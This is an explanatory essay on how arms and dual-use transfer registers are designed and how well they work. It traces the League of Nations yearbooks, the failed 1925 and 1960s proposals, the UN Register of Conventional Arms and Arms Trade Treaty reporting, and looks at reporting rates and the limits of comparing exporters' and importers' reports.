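# Public reporting of arms and dual-use technology transfers: how transfer registers are designed and whether they work

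## What a transfer register is and what it is meant to achieve

A transfer register is a standing record of who sent which weapons or sensitive technology to whom. A central office compiles it from reports that states or companies submit in a common format, then shares it with other states, a legislature or the public. The transfers may be sales, gifts, loans or electronic transmissions. The items range from tanks and missiles to dual-use items, which are goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. For example, a machine tool may be able to cut parts for a car or a missile.

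The United Nations' *Study on ways and means of promoting transparency in international transfers* (1991), written by a group of government experts, counts a register of arms transfers among the oldest proposals for making the arms trade more transparent. The group recommended a worldwide register, and in December 1991 the UN General Assembly created the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments can report their yearly imports and exports of heavy weapons. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which sets common rules for the trade, added its own reporting system.

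The 1991 experts held that a transfer happens when control over an item passes to a recipient outside the supplier state. The item does not always have to cross a border, and crossing one is not enough. A state that ships tanks to its own garrison abroad has not transferred them, but it does so if the garrison hands them to the host country's army, even if the tanks never leave the base. The experts had more trouble deciding what counts as arms, such as whether a helicopter without weapon fittings does. Defining arms as everything an army buys would include fuel and medical supplies. The group gave up on a definition that would settle every case.

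A register records transfers but does not restrict them. An export ban stops a class of transfers, a licensing system has an official who rules on each application and can refuse it, and an inspection system sends people to look at the goods. A state can comply fully with a register while reporting a shipment that its neighbours find appalling. The United Nations experts wrote that transparency measures are "not in themselves measures of limitation or restriction". The four systems still depend on one another. A government can report only the trade it knows about, so a register needs working licensing and customs offices, and the experts suggested minimum standards of national control for that reason. They also thought that reported figures could later help to verify a limit on transfers, if states ever agreed on one.

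### One entry and the choices behind it

Suppose that Ardonia sells armoured vehicles to Belmark (both countries are invented). The entry might read:

| Exporter | Importer | Item | Number | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ardonia | Belmark | Armoured combat vehicles | 40 | 2025 |

This is close to the minimum the experts had in mind: supplier, recipient, type of arms, quantity and date of delivery. It depends on a series of decisions by the register's designers, even though it looks simple.

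One choice is whether the exporting government, the importing government or the manufacturer must report. The experts expected most exporters to want the buyer's consent before giving details. They still expected exporters to find reporting easier than importers would, because a state's security depends less on what it sells than on what it buys. Later practice fits that expectation. Wezeman (2019), in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that nine of the ten largest exporters of major arms in 2013–17 reported for 2017, compared with three of the ten largest importers.

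A register also needs a list of the items it covers. If the list includes only complete weapons, Ardonia's spare engines and training team go unrecorded. A broad list reveals more, but a narrow one is easier to start with, and the UN began with seven categories of heavy weapon. The level of detail in each report matters too. Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin (2022), in *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*, point out that Russia reported delivering 12 combat aircraft to Vietnam in 2021 without naming the type, whereas Belarus reported delivering four MiG-29 fighters to Serbia. Serbia's neighbours can work out what those aircraft can do, while Vietnam's neighbours know only how many were delivered.

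The number 40 is also ambiguous because it may be what Ardonia's government authorised or what Belmark actually received. An export licence is a government's permission for a particular export, and the exporter may use it late, in part or never. Small Arms Survey's *Analysing Arms Flows* reproduces an extract from Albania's 2014 report that gives both figures. For one consignment of SKS rifles, the licensed value was $918,400 and the delivered value was $119,720. For all exports to that buyer country, the licensed value was about three and a half times the delivered value.

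*Transparency mechanism for an ATT* (Kytömäki, 2023), a paper that dates from the 2011 negotiations on the Arms Trade Treaty, argues against a system in which some states report licences and others report deliveries. A licence and its delivery often fall in different years, and one licence can cover several batches. Most advocates of reporting preferred licences, partly because the licence is the political decision and partly because governments keep better records of licences than of shipments. Kytömäki wanted states to report both. Article 13(3) of the treaty, as quoted in the Stimson Center's *Taking Stock of ATT Annual Reports* (2022), calls for a yearly report on "authorized or actual" exports and imports, which allows the mixture she advised against.

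What a reader can do with an entry depends on when it is published. Under the treaty, states report by 31 May on the previous calendar year. Vehicles that reached Belmark in January 2025 would therefore be reported about 17 months later, and vehicles that arrived that December about five months later. The alternative is advance notification, in which a government gives notice before it approves or ships a transfer, so that others can object while the transfer can still be stopped.

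The designers must also decide whether reports are public or restricted to governments, a secretariat or a legislative committee, and what happens when a state doesn't report. A blank beside Belmark's name could mean that it bought nothing or that nobody in the ministry filled in the form, which is why states are invited to file a nil report, a statement that they made no transfers of the listed kinds. What else happens when a report is missing depends on whether Belmark was obliged to submit one.

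### Duties, requests and readers

The 1991 experts distinguished voluntary arrangements, which a state can leave at any time, from political commitments and legally binding ones. The UN Register relies on a yearly request to all member states to report their transfers. The Arms Trade Treaty legally requires its members to report by a deadline, although Article 13(3) names no penalty for missing it.

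Does the duty make a difference? For 2017, Wezeman counted reports from 54 of the 89 states that owed one under the treaty, or 61 per cent, against 25 per cent of UN members for the Register. The raw gap proves little, since governments that join an arms treaty are probably the more willing ones anyway. A better clue is that 18 UN members reported to the treaty secretariat and not to the UN Register, when the two ask for nearly the same data. These governments had already collected the figures. They met the duty and let the request go. (Another 35 treaty members had not met the duty either, ten months after the deadline.)

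A member of the Arms Trade Treaty can meet its duty to report under Article 13(3) with a report that only other members may read. Costa and Holtom (2026), in *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers*, found that this has become common. Four states restricted their reports for 2015, and 24 of the reports for 2024 are not public. Governments can't be ranked on a single scale from secretive to open, because what they tell their parliaments, their allies and their rivals are separate decisions. The Dutch government publishes the licences it refuses, with the destination, the end user and the reason, although the treaty requires no report on refusals. Some other European governments share their refusals only with fellow EU members. It matters who can read a register, because the benefits that people claim for reporting depend on different readers.

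### What reporting might change

The oldest claim for transfer registers is that they reduce rival states' fear of surprise or of a hidden build-up. Diplomats call steps with this aim, such as sharing military data, confidence-building measures, and they class registers among them. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, says the results include less ambiguity and tension, as well as early warning that gives diplomats time to act.

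A third country, Corvia, borders Belmark. If Corvia's generals had guessed that Belmark was buying 100 armoured vehicles, a register entry of 40 may lead them to cancel some of their own purchases. If they had guessed ten, the same entry may lead them to buy more. The United Nations experts argued that information could dampen arms races driven by exaggerated estimates, but conceded that in some cases it could lead a state to buy more than it would have without it.

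This makes the claim hard to test, because a fall in Corvia's purchases after publication can be credited to reassurance and a rise to warning. The results count as evidence only if they were predicted in advance. If Corvia is reassured, its published estimates of Belmark's forces should move towards the reported numbers, and its counter-purchases should shrink in the cases where it had overestimated. If Corvia is warned, it should raise the entry with Belmark or the UN before the vehicles are in service, which is hard to do with a report that arrives up to 17 months late. A restricted report would be enough for all of this, provided that Corvia is among the governments allowed to read it.

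The second claim is that when voters, legislators and journalists learn that their government arms a regime they dislike, they make the next sale politically harder. Restricted reports are much less useful for this purpose. UNODA's *Transparency in armaments* describes voluntary reporting as a sign that a government is ready for scrutiny by media and academia. The 1991 experts were more cautious, calling it a "widely held assumption" that the prospect of a bad public reaction dissuades states from some transfers.

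If the assumption holds, legislators and reporters should cite register entries when they criticise a sale, and some of that criticism should lead to a cancelled licence or a new condition. Exports to the most objectionable buyers should also fall further among states that publish than among similar states that do not. Much of the effect might still be impossible to observe. The United Nations experts noted that expecting publicity could change how states behave, even when publication comes late, and nobody can count the sales that a minister decided not to propose. Any effect that is found might also have another explanation, because countries with a lively press and a strong parliament are more likely both to publish and to turn down objectionable sales.

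The third claim is that reporting exposes diversion, the passing of an item to a user or use that the exporter did not authorise. The tool is mirror comparison, which means checking the exporter's report of a transfer against the importer's report of the same transfer. Suppose that both governments report for 2025:

| Item | Ardonia: exports to Belmark | Belmark: imports from Ardonia |
|---|---|---|
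| Armoured combat vehicles | 40 | 30 |
| Artillery pieces | 12 | 12 |

Belmark reports ten fewer vehicles than Ardonia. A broker may have sent them to a militia. The gap could also arise if a ship left Ardonia in December and docked in January, in which case Belmark's report for 2026 should include ten extra vehicles. Ardonia may have counted licences while Belmark counted deliveries, or Belmark may list the ambulance version of the vehicle under another heading. The artillery figures match, but they would still match if an officer in Belmark sold four of the guns across the border next year, because both reports cover only transfers between the two countries in 2025.

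UNODA (2022), in *Ukraine. Small Arms and Light Weapons*, calls the request for reports of both exports and imports a "built-in verification mechanism", while admitting that not all reports match. That description is generous, given how few entries matched in two comparisons. Wezeman compared exporters' and importers' reports to the UN Register for 2017, counting a difference of up to 25 per cent as a match. Of the 306 lines in the exporters' reports, 78 did not belong in the register or contained errors in the number of units, six named no recipient, and 141 had no counterpart. Of the 81 lines he could check, 20 matched. The result was worse for small arms. Control Arms (2018), a coalition that campaigns for the treaty, reported that only six per cent of 435 export entries in the 2016 data from 17 countries corresponded exactly with the import entries.

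Figures like these make a mismatch weak evidence of diversion. If nearly all of the 435 entries describe honest transfers, then about 94 in 100 honest transfers fail an exact match. Even if every diverted transfer failed too, a mismatch would raise the odds of diversion by at most about six per cent. The Small Arms Survey handbook adds that records rarely align even between two open governments, and that it is extremely difficult to find out why a particular pair disagrees without the shipping papers. For the claim to hold, investigators who follow up mismatches would have to find diverted weapons at least occasionally.

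According to Holtom and colleagues, the investigation behind the best-known success began with a hijacking, not with a gap between two reports. Ukraine's entry in the UN Register for 2007 listed tanks, artillery and small arms for Kenya. In 2008, shortly after Ukraine submitted it, pirates seized a ship carrying more Ukrainian arms to Kenya, and journalists and arms specialists working with the UN established that at least some of the weapons for Kenya had gone on to South Sudan. Holtom and colleagues credit the entry with informing confidential talks between governments and, because it was public, with allowing an open debate about Kenya's conduct. The register provided an official statement of where the weapons were supposed to be, which others could compare with what they found. This is nearer to what the experts of 1991 expected, since they gave transparency only an indirect role against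 a trade that is clandestine by definition.

Governments object to transfer registers for several reasons. Defence ministries say an enemy could learn from a list of deliveries what to prepare for, and Holtom and colleagues expected that worry to keep details of the arms sent to Ukraine out of public reports. Exporters plead commercial confidentiality, and the treaty lets states leave out commercially sensitive information. Officials with small staffs complain of the paperwork. Wilton Park's *Transparency and reporting and use of information* lists that burden, along with security and political sensitivity, among the reasons states do not report. Importers object that a register of transfers exposes them, while a country that builds its own tanks need not report them. The UN does invite states to report what they buy from their own factories, but only four did so in 2022.

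## The League of Nations yearbooks and the proposals that failed before 1991

Importing states were already making that complaint in 1925, when governments met in Geneva to negotiate a treaty on the arms trade. The demand for publicity had come out of the First World War, which many people blamed partly on private arms makers. In 1921 a commission of the League of Nations, the interwar predecessor of the United Nations, set out the charges against these firms, including spreading war scares, bribing officials and swaying opinion through newspapers they controlled. Colonial powers worried instead that dealers would sell the war's surplus rifles in Africa and the Middle East.

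In Article 8 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, members promised one another full and frank information about their armaments. Lincove (2018), in *Data for Peace*, traces the League's whole programme of arms statistics to that article. He finds that many supporters of disarmament believed data could sway both the public and national leaders, and the League expected published figures to build trust between states. People make the same two claims for registers today.

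The League's Disarmament Section had to produce the figures. Ikonomou (2021) shows in *The Administrative Anatomy of Failure* that the great powers gave it less autonomy than other parts of the secretariat and soon confined it to producing information. In April 1923 it had eleven staff, one of them a statistics clerk. Ikonomou argues that its output gave negotiators unreliable information and led the public to expect too much.

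### A yearbook made from customs returns

The League's main publication on the trade was its *Statistical Year-Book of the Trade in Arms and Ammunition*. Mehrl and Thurner (2024), in *The Interwar Period International Trade in Arms*, count fourteen volumes, the first in 1924 and then one a year from 1926 to 1938. The League invited governments to send their ordinary foreign trade and customs statistics instead of filling in a special form. When a government sent nothing, the staff looked for its figures in other open sources. This made the yearbook cheap to produce and hard to boycott, but it also meant that the tables reproduced each country's own way of counting.

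The League of Nations (1938) published the last volume in October of that year. It covers 60 countries and 64 colonies, protectorates and mandated territories. The first part gives the value of each country's exports and imports in national currency, by type of goods or by partner country, with quantities where the sources had them. The second part converts these values into former US gold dollars to make countries comparable. The third reprints the detailed official figures behind the other two. In the tables, a dash means nil or negligible, and a row of dots means the information was not available. Modern registers use the nil report to draw nearly the same distinction.

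The categories were a bigger problem, because countries had no common list of arms. One customs service might record a rifle as a weapon of war and another might record it as sporting goods. The editors removed an item from the country tables only if the official source explicitly called it sporting. Explosives were often listed under "chemicals", with no way to separate military from industrial ones. The editors claimed only that most of the figures in the first part concerned war material.

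The yearbooks also described the limits of mirror comparison. Suppose an Albanian merchant buys Belgian rifles from a dealer in Italy. Albania recorded the country where goods were made, so its return would show an import from Belgium. If Belgium recorded the country to which it had consigned the rifles, its return would show an export to Italy. The two entries would not match, even though nobody had lied or diverted anything. To keep the book short, the summary tables also grouped small trading partners as "Other Countries", usually when a partner's share was no more than 5 per cent. A reader could therefore miss a small but politically sensitive shipment without checking the detailed tables.

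### What the interwar record shows about rearmament

Few researchers used the yearbooks as data, probably because so little in them is standardised. Mehrl and Thurner scanned all fourteen volumes and used software to read the tables. They converted the weights to metric tons and the values to US dollars of 1928–29, and sorted the national labels into a common set of weapon types. Each volume covers several earlier years, so they had to work out whether similar entries were revisions of one transfer or separate transfers. Three times they checked a random one per cent of the cleaned entries against the printed pages and corrected the causes of the errors they found. Seven per cent of the transfers had only a weight or a number of items, so they estimated the missing values, where they could, from entries that gave both a quantity and a value.

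That work covers small arms, artillery, ammunition and explosives up to 1937. The yearbooks left out warships, military aircraft and armoured vehicles entirely, so Mehrl and Thurner collected those transfers for 1920 to 1939 from reference works on ships, air forces, manufacturers and particular wars. This second part is more open to revision, though they report that the last sources they consulted added little. The largest traders over the whole period were:

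| Weapons | Largest exporter | Largest importer | In the yearbooks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small arms, artillery, ammunition, explosives | Britain, $41.3 million | Australia, $20.8 million | Yes |
| Military aircraft | France, 3,136 | Poland, 1,337 | No |
| Armoured vehicles | France, 571 | China, 397 | No |
| Warships | Britain, 249,248 tons | Spain, 87,262 tons | No |

The omissions matter a great deal for the 1930s. According to Mehrl and Thurner, the trade covered by the yearbooks peaked in the late 1920s, while countries traded aircraft and armoured vehicles mostly in the second half of the 1930s. Anyone who followed rearmament through the yearbooks would have seen a trade that was past its peak. The ten largest aircraft exporters delivered 11,677 aircraft between the wars, none of which appeared in the yearbooks.

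Even a complete record of transfers would have missed most of Germany's rearmament, because Germany built its new air force and tank divisions largely in its own factories. The Treaty of Versailles had also forbidden Germany to import or export war material, and for countries under such bans the League's staff put only sporting arms into the general summary. Mehrl and Thurner nevertheless rank Germany fourth among exporters in the yearbook categories, with $27.9 million. This ranking can't establish whether Germany breached the treaty on a large scale, because the total may include hunting guns and industrial explosives, and it runs to 1937, by which time Germany had openly repudiated the treaty's military clauses.

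The reporting also got worse as the danger grew. Nokhim Sloutzki, who had worked in the League's secretariat and published a study of the yearbook figures in 1941, noted that some countries stopped publishing their trade in war arms after the League's Disarmament Conference failed in 1934. He added that the figures left out clandestine trade and that even official customs declarations could be false. The last yearbook has only brief details on 1937 for some countries, with a promise of more in the next edition, which the League never published.

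The yearbooks can show who supplied rifles, guns and ammunition to whom in the open trade, and roughly on what scale. Some evidence suggests that this would have been useful to a worried neighbour. Mehrl and Thurner tested whether a country's arms trade was correlated with its military spending from 1920 to 1937, controlling for national income, population, wars, neighbours' budgets and other factors. Countries that imported more small arms also spent more on their armed forces, in all four versions of the model. They found no such link for imports of ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. A jump in a neighbour's small-arms imports was therefore weak evidence that its military budget was rising too. Trade figures can't show whether any government read the yearbooks this way, or bought fewer weapons because of them.

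### The 1925 convention and the importers' objection

Governments had twice tried to create a legal duty to publish. The convention they signed at Saint-Germain in 1919 required a licence for every export of weapons of war, banned most sales of firearms to large parts of Africa and the Middle East, and called for yearly statistics on the licences issued. The United States would not ratify it, and other producing countries were unwilling to restrict their firms while American firms faced no such limits.

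The second attempt was the arms trade convention signed at Geneva in June 1925, which never entered into force. It would have let governments allow exports of weapons made purely for war only to another government or to a buyer that government had approved. Weapons that also had civilian uses would have needed a licence or an export declaration. Within two months of the end of each quarter, each party would have had to publish the value and the weight or number of the items traded, broken down by country. Separate returns would have covered aircraft exports and warships built for foreign navies, both of which the yearbooks left out. A rifle shipment in January would have appeared in print by the end of May, a year earlier than the Arms Trade Treaty requires.

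The convention needed fourteen ratifications to take effect. Several governments ratified only on condition that other arms-producing countries did so too, so each waited for the others. The US Senate did not give its consent until 1935, and the convention never entered into force.

States without arms industries had objected to the published returns from the start. If a country buys all its weapons abroad, a list of its imports is close to a list of everything its army receives. The conference partly accepted this objection and allowed Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Poland and Romania to keep their trade out of the returns until the Soviet Union, their neighbour, joined the convention.

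Mehrl and Thurner's figures support the objection. In the categories that the yearbooks covered, Estonia, with little more than a million inhabitants, imported $10.9 million worth of arms over the period, compared with $9.2 million for the United States and $8.1 million for France. These figures do not show that Estonia was arming faster than France, because the French army got most of its weapons from French factories, whose domestic sales did not appear in customs records.

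The convention might not have made the exposure much worse. Exporters' customs returns already named the buyers, so an importer could not keep its purchases out of the yearbook by staying silent. Some importers may have tried, since Sloutzki found that importers reported less trade than exporters did. Counting practices should have made reported imports higher, because countries included goods in transit more often in import figures than in export figures. Under-reporting by importers is the simplest explanation, although mismatched categories and missing returns could account for part of the gap.

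The obvious way to answer the importers' objection was to publish figures on production as well as trade. The 1925 conference called for early attention to the manufacture of arms, and a League of Nations committee later set up one sub-committee on manufacture and another on trade, both with the same Polish chairman. A third, technical group worked on a list of weapons for both subjects, helped by an expert who had been drafting the arms section of a common customs tariff. But publishing production figures would have required the producing countries to give up the secrecy that made the original scheme tolerable to them, and no treaty on manufacture followed. The importers' objection was a good argument for a wider register, but in practice it helped to prevent any binding register. The same objection returned in the 1990s, when the UN Register of Conventional Arms began.

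### The United Nations proposals of 1965 and 1968

The UN's first plan for military openness after 1945 did not cover the arms trade. In 1948 the General Assembly asked for proposals under which an international body would receive, check and publish figures on each state's conventional weapons and forces. These figures would have included weapons made in a country's own factories as well as imported ones. The Soviet Union vetoed the resulting plan in the Security Council in 1949.

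When the idea of a register returned in the 1960s, it covered only transfers. Malta submitted a draft resolution, the United Nations' *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1965), on 30 November 1965. It failed in the First Committee, where the General Assembly's members discuss disarmament.

Denmark, Iceland, Malta and Norway tried again on 21 November 1968 with a more cautious text. Their draft, recorded in the United Nations' *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (1968), would have surveyed governments rather than created a register. The Secretary-General would have asked them whether they would accept a duty to register all imports and exports of conventional arms, ammunition and implements of war, and whether they would let him publish the information at regular intervals. He would have reported the answers to the Assembly a year later.

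The United States spoke for the draft on 5 December. Its delegate, William Foster, called arms transfers a subject "where progress is needed" and said that the inquiry would let governments think about it and state their views. This did not commit any government to a register. Arms transfers also seem to have been a lower priority than nuclear testing, which takes up by far the most space in Foster's long speech, while his remarks on the draft fill one short paragraph (United Nations, *First Committee, 1630th Meeting*, 1968).

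Later the same day Denmark announced that the sponsors would not press for a vote, so the First Committee never formally rejected the 1968 proposal. The sponsors settled for a clause in another resolution, which sent all the First Committee's disarmament papers to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. The First Committee approved that resolution by 109 votes to none, with four abstentions. The Canadian delegate had already answered one likely objection in the Eighteen-Nation Committee, that curbing the arms traffic would not count as disarmament. He thought it made little sense to supply countries with heavy weapons if they were soon expected to give them up.

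In 1976 a British Foreign Office minister told an MP that the 1965 proposal and the 1968 proposal for a questionnaire had failed mainly because developing countries did not want their arms purchases publicised, according to Hansard (1976), the record of the British Parliament. He saw no sign that a new proposal would do better. This is one government's recollection, and Britain, as a large arms exporter, had reason to blame the buyers. The explanation is still plausible, because the 1968 draft, like the 1925 convention, left out the arms a state made for itself.

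If the buyers hoped to keep their purchases private, they failed. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, soon published an unofficial "Arms Trade Register" for 1968, listing every transaction involving third world countries that its researchers could find. The draft resolution would have applied to the trade of all states, but SIPRI's list left out weapons that industrial countries sold to one another. The developing countries therefore ended up with a more lopsided record than the one they had resisted.

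## The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms

The General Assembly returned to the idea in December 1988, when it asked for the study that the government experts finished in July 1991. In August 1990, before the study was finished, Iraq invaded Kuwait, a much smaller neighbour, and overran it in two days. Iraq had spent the 1980s buying tanks, combat aircraft and missiles, mostly from the Soviet Union, France and China, and after the invasion France sent troops to fight the army it had helped to equip.

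The United Nations inquiry began before the invasion, but the experts finished their work with what they called "a sense of urgency". The General Assembly created the Register on 9 December 1991 in resolution 46/36 L, with 150 votes in favour, none against and two abstentions, according to UNODA.

A register would probably have added little warning of the invasion. On the timetable adopted in 1991, a report on Iraq's imports for 1989 would have been due on 30 April 1990, three months before the attack, but the suppliers already knew what they had sold, and SIPRI was already publishing estimates of the total. A register would have added official figures, in one place, that no supplier could dismiss as guesswork. It would not have included the machine tools and chemicals that Iraq had bought abroad for its nuclear, missile and chemical weapons programmes, which were much of what alarmed governments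 most after the war, because the Register covers only finished weapons.

### What the Assembly asked governments to report

The Assembly's declared aim was to prevent the "excessive and destabilizing accumulation of arms". In the text that UNODA lists as the Register's basis, it also said that openness would build confidence, ease tensions and help states show restraint. It did not define "excessive" or appoint anyone to judge what qualified, and it reaffirmed every state's right to acquire arms for self-defence. A government can therefore report all its purchases and claim to be serving the Assembly's aim, even if those purchases frighten its neighbours.

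The annex to the resolution opened the Register to representatives of member states and did not mention the public, but the UN published the returns. In a summary, the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, treats this publicity as part of the design because it lets the public pressure states whose transfers look irresponsible.

Reporting is voluntary. The Assembly "calls upon" members to report their arms imports and exports each year, but only "invites" them to include their existing stocks and purchases from domestic producers.

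The return covers seven categories of heavy weapon, for which the Assembly set thresholds of size, calibre or range. A group of governmental experts reviews the Register about every three years, and several of these groups have changed the definitions:

| Category | What counted in 1991 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | At least 16.5 tonnes, with a main gun of at least 75 mm | |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Built to carry four or more infantry soldiers, or armed with a gun of at least 20 mm or an anti-tank missile launcher | |
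| Large-calibre artillery | At least 100 mm | 75 mm (2003) |
| Combat aircraft | Armed, fixed-wing or variable-wing | Armed drones named (2016) |
| Attack helicopters | Armed with guided weapons and a fire-control system | Armed rotary-wing drones added (2022) |
| Warships | At least 850 tonnes | 750, then 500 tonnes (2006) |
| Missiles and launchers | Range of at least 25 km | Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles added (2003) |

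For each category, a government reports the number of items and the country that supplied or received them. An exporter also names the country of origin if the weapons came from elsewhere. The rules apply to gifts, barter and credit deals as well as cash sales.

States can fully meet the resolution's request by reporting only the number of weapons. They may give the model in a "Remarks" column, which China and Russia have left empty for thirty years, as Holtom and colleagues point out. The missile category is even less informative, because it counts missiles and their launchers together. A state that buys 4 launchers and 96 missiles can report 100 items, and so can a state that buys 50 of each, even though the second state gets about half as many missiles and can fire far more of them at once.

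The definitions are also hard to apply to some drones. UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems* groups fixed-wing drones that fire missiles or drop bombs with combat aircraft, and rotary-wing ones with helicopters. This wording suits drones that release a weapon and fly home better than it suits loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it. A government might report a loitering munition as a missile if it can fly 25 kilometres, or might not report it at all. Commercial quadcopters are even less likely to be reported, since they may be exported as camera drones and fitted with explosives by the soldiers who fly them.

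### Small arms and the "seven-plus-one" formula

The Register's 1991 list left out rifles and machine guns, although most governments trade these weapons more often than any others. They have been added gradually. From 2003 states could send figures on small arms as background information, and the 2006 expert group gave them an optional form for this. The United Nations (2016) expert report proposed a trial of "seven plus one", under which states report small arms alongside the seven categories, on a separate form. The 2022 expert group wrote a description of small arms to go directly below the seven categories, where UNODA said readers would be more likely to see it. Small arms still have a lower status than tanks, because the General Assembly asks for data on them only from states "in a position to do so", and any government can use that wording as a reason not to report.

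Supporters of a full eighth category argue that it would bring back countries that buy few tanks but suffer from smuggled rifles. Holtom and colleagues cite African and Latin American states that report to the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers small arms, but not to the Register. This is suggestive, but the treaty also requires its parties to report, and nobody can separate the effect of that duty from the effect of covering small arms from these cases alone. Voluntary reporting on small arms gives the argument little support. By 2016, 88 states had sent data on small arms at least once, but the yearly average fell from 44 states in 2008–2011 to 30 in 2012–2015. When the Assembly asked members whether the lack of a full category kept them from taking part, only five states and the European Union sent their views between 2013 and 2015.

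Including small arms also makes a nil report harder to prepare. An official in a small country can often confirm from memory that the army imported no tanks or warships last year, but has to search the files to confirm that nobody imported a pistol for the police or the army. The present rules allow for this with two kinds of nil report, one for the seven categories and one for all eight.

### The states that refused

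Before the Register was created, Egypt proposed extending it beyond finished arms to cover production, stockpiles, delivery systems and transfers of weapons technology, in amendments dated 14 November 1991 (UN General Assembly, *General and Complete Disarmament*, 1991). The sponsors kept the focus on transfers, made reporting of holdings and domestic production optional, and promised to consider expanding the Register soon.

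Egypt and other Arab states have complained about this ever since, and about the absence of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Their main concern is Israel, which builds many of its own weapons and, most analysts believe, has nuclear ones. A record of conventional imports would show neither, but it would show nearly everything received by an Arab army that buys its equipment abroad. Most governments in the region do not take part. Between 2012 and 2015, Lebanon and Qatar were the only Middle Eastern states to file a return.

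Weapons of mass destruction would have been very hard to fit into the Register, because Israel neither confirms nor denies having them and would be unlikely to do so in a report to the UN. The General Assembly passed the subject to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, and the expert group of 2000 agreed that the Register covered only conventional arms.

The complaint about holdings and production is much stronger. Estonia and its neighbours raised the same objection in 1925, and governments could meet it by filling in a few more columns. By 2016, 54 states had reported their holdings at least once and 48 had reported purchases from their own factories. But an average of only ten states a year reported domestic purchases in 2012–2015, down from 21 in the previous four years. Mensah and Holtom, in *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?*, note that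 every expert group has considered raising the status of these reports. The only change in three decades was a reference form that a group supplied in 2022 for states that choose to report.

China left for a different reason. It filed returns from 1993 but stopped in 1998 because the United States had reported US arms sales to Taiwan. China regards Taiwan as a province and objected to its being listed as a recipient in a register kept for states. It resumed reporting in 2007, after the United States had stopped listing the sales. The Register regained a large exporter but left out deliveries to one of the places where a war between major powers is most likely. For anyone who wants the Register to warn of dangerous build-ups, that loss outweighed the gain, although the sales were public knowledge in Washington anyway.

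### How many states report

Governments first filed in 1993, for transfers in 1992, and about 90 of them took part. The number rose to a peak of around 124 at the start of the century and had fallen by more than half by 2012. The United Nations experts of 2016 gave the share of nil reports for several years. The table splits the returns on that basis, using the average share for 2000–2003 in the first row:

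| Year of filing | Returns | Nil reports | Returns with transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 124 | about 73 | about 51 |
| 2007 | 113 | about 60 | about 53 |
| 2012 | 52 | about 13 | about 39 |
| 2013 | 69 | about 23 | about 46 |
| 2014 | 59 | about 18 | about 41 |
| 2015 | 54 | about 14 | about 40 |

The number of returns filed with the Register fell by 61 between 2007 and 2012. About 47 of the lost returns were nil reports, so most of the states that stopped filing had previously had no transfers to declare. Returns that listed transfers fell by about a quarter, which is a real loss but much smaller than the fall in total returns.

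The missing nil reports still matter to neighbouring states. If Belmark files a nil report, Corvia has an official statement that Belmark bought no tanks, and it can complain if tanks turn up. If Belmark files nothing, Corvia has no such statement to cite. The 2016 experts considered nil reports as valuable for building trust as reports of transfers, and they proposed a "rolling" version that stays valid for up to three years. This saves paperwork, but a state that files one in 2026 is partly stating what it intends to buy, so the Register will contain forecasts among its records of past transfers.

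Counts for later years depend heavily on when they are made. The 2022 expert group regretted that only 37 states had filed that year, compared with 124 in 2001. But it was counting within weeks of the deadline, and many governments file late. Of the 69 returns in 2013, only 21 had arrived by the 31 May deadline, which replaced 30 April after a proposal by the 1997 expert group. The total for 2022 had reached 41 by September and eventually came to about 65, according to figures from the Arms Trade Treaty secretariat, which also show about 79 for 2023. UNODA counted 71 in 2024 and 75 in 2025, and about 72 had arrived by late August 2026. Part of this recovery comes from treaty members that let the UN reuse their treaty reports as Register returns, as 41 did for 2025.

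The decline in reporting differed greatly by region. Seventeen African states reported in 2001 and again in 2003, and none did in 2015. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the number fell from 26 in 2002 to eight in 2015. Reporting held up better in Eastern Europe and in the group of Western European and other states. In 2012, the lowest year for both groups, 16 of 23 states in the first and 18 of 30 in the second reported. European governments already exchange similar figures through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a regional security body, so they have done much of the work by the time the UN requests a report.

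Few governments oppose the Register openly. About 155 members voted for it in 2011 and in 2013, and none voted against. But 69 of the 163 that voted for it at least once in those two years filed no reports between 2011 and 2015. Only eight of the 69 had never reported; the other 61 had reported before and stopped. The 2022 experts blamed short-staffed ministries, overlapping requests from other bodies and a feeling that the Register has little to do with terrorism or organised crime, which worry many governments more than their neighbours' heavy weapons. The UN also had few staff for the Register. In 2016 the experts were still discussing whether it needed one full-time support assistant.

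UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 per cent of the volume of the arms trade, even though many states do not report. This is possible because a few countries sell most of the weapons. Holtom and colleagues cite SIPRI estimates that the top 20 exporters accounted for 98 per cent of the trade in major arms in 2012–2021, and all of the top 20 have reported at least once. An average of 31 states a year reported exports in 2012–2015, about as many as in the four years before. The number reporting imports fell from 42 to 27.

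The Register has therefore become mainly a record of sales reported by exporters. Readers can still follow most of the trade in heavy weapons, though the Chinese and Russian entries are thin. However, readers now have fewer chances to check an entry against the importer's own report.

### Checking a real transfer

The sale of Ukrainian arms to Kenya, some of which went on to South Sudan, shows what such a check can do. An analyst would take each line of Ukraine's exports for 2007 and look for the same category and number among Kenya's imports from Ukraine. Kenya could have answered in three ways:

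| Kenya's return for 2007 | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The same weapons, from Ukraine | A match |
| A nil report | A conflict, with the cause unknown |
| No return | Nothing to compare |

A Kenyan return that matched Ukraine's would have been the most misleading result. Kenya's government said that the weapons were for its own army, and an official whose report was consistent with that claim would have given the same figures as Ukraine. Both returns could have been true, because Kenya did receive weapons from Ukraine and the diversion happened afterwards. A nil report would have looked suspicious, but it could also have come from a clerk who counted transfers by date of payment. Filing no report would have attracted no attention, since an average of only five African states a year reported in 2008–2011.

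The second leg should have been recorded separately, as an export from Kenya. But South Sudan was still part of Sudan in 2007 and did not become a UN member until 2011, so the form had no proper row for a delivery to the southern army. The government in Khartoum, which had fought that army for two decades, could hardly have confirmed the delivery as an import.

The ship that pirates seized in 2008 was carrying a later consignment, which belonged in the returns for 2008, so its seizure could not confirm or refute the entry for 2007.

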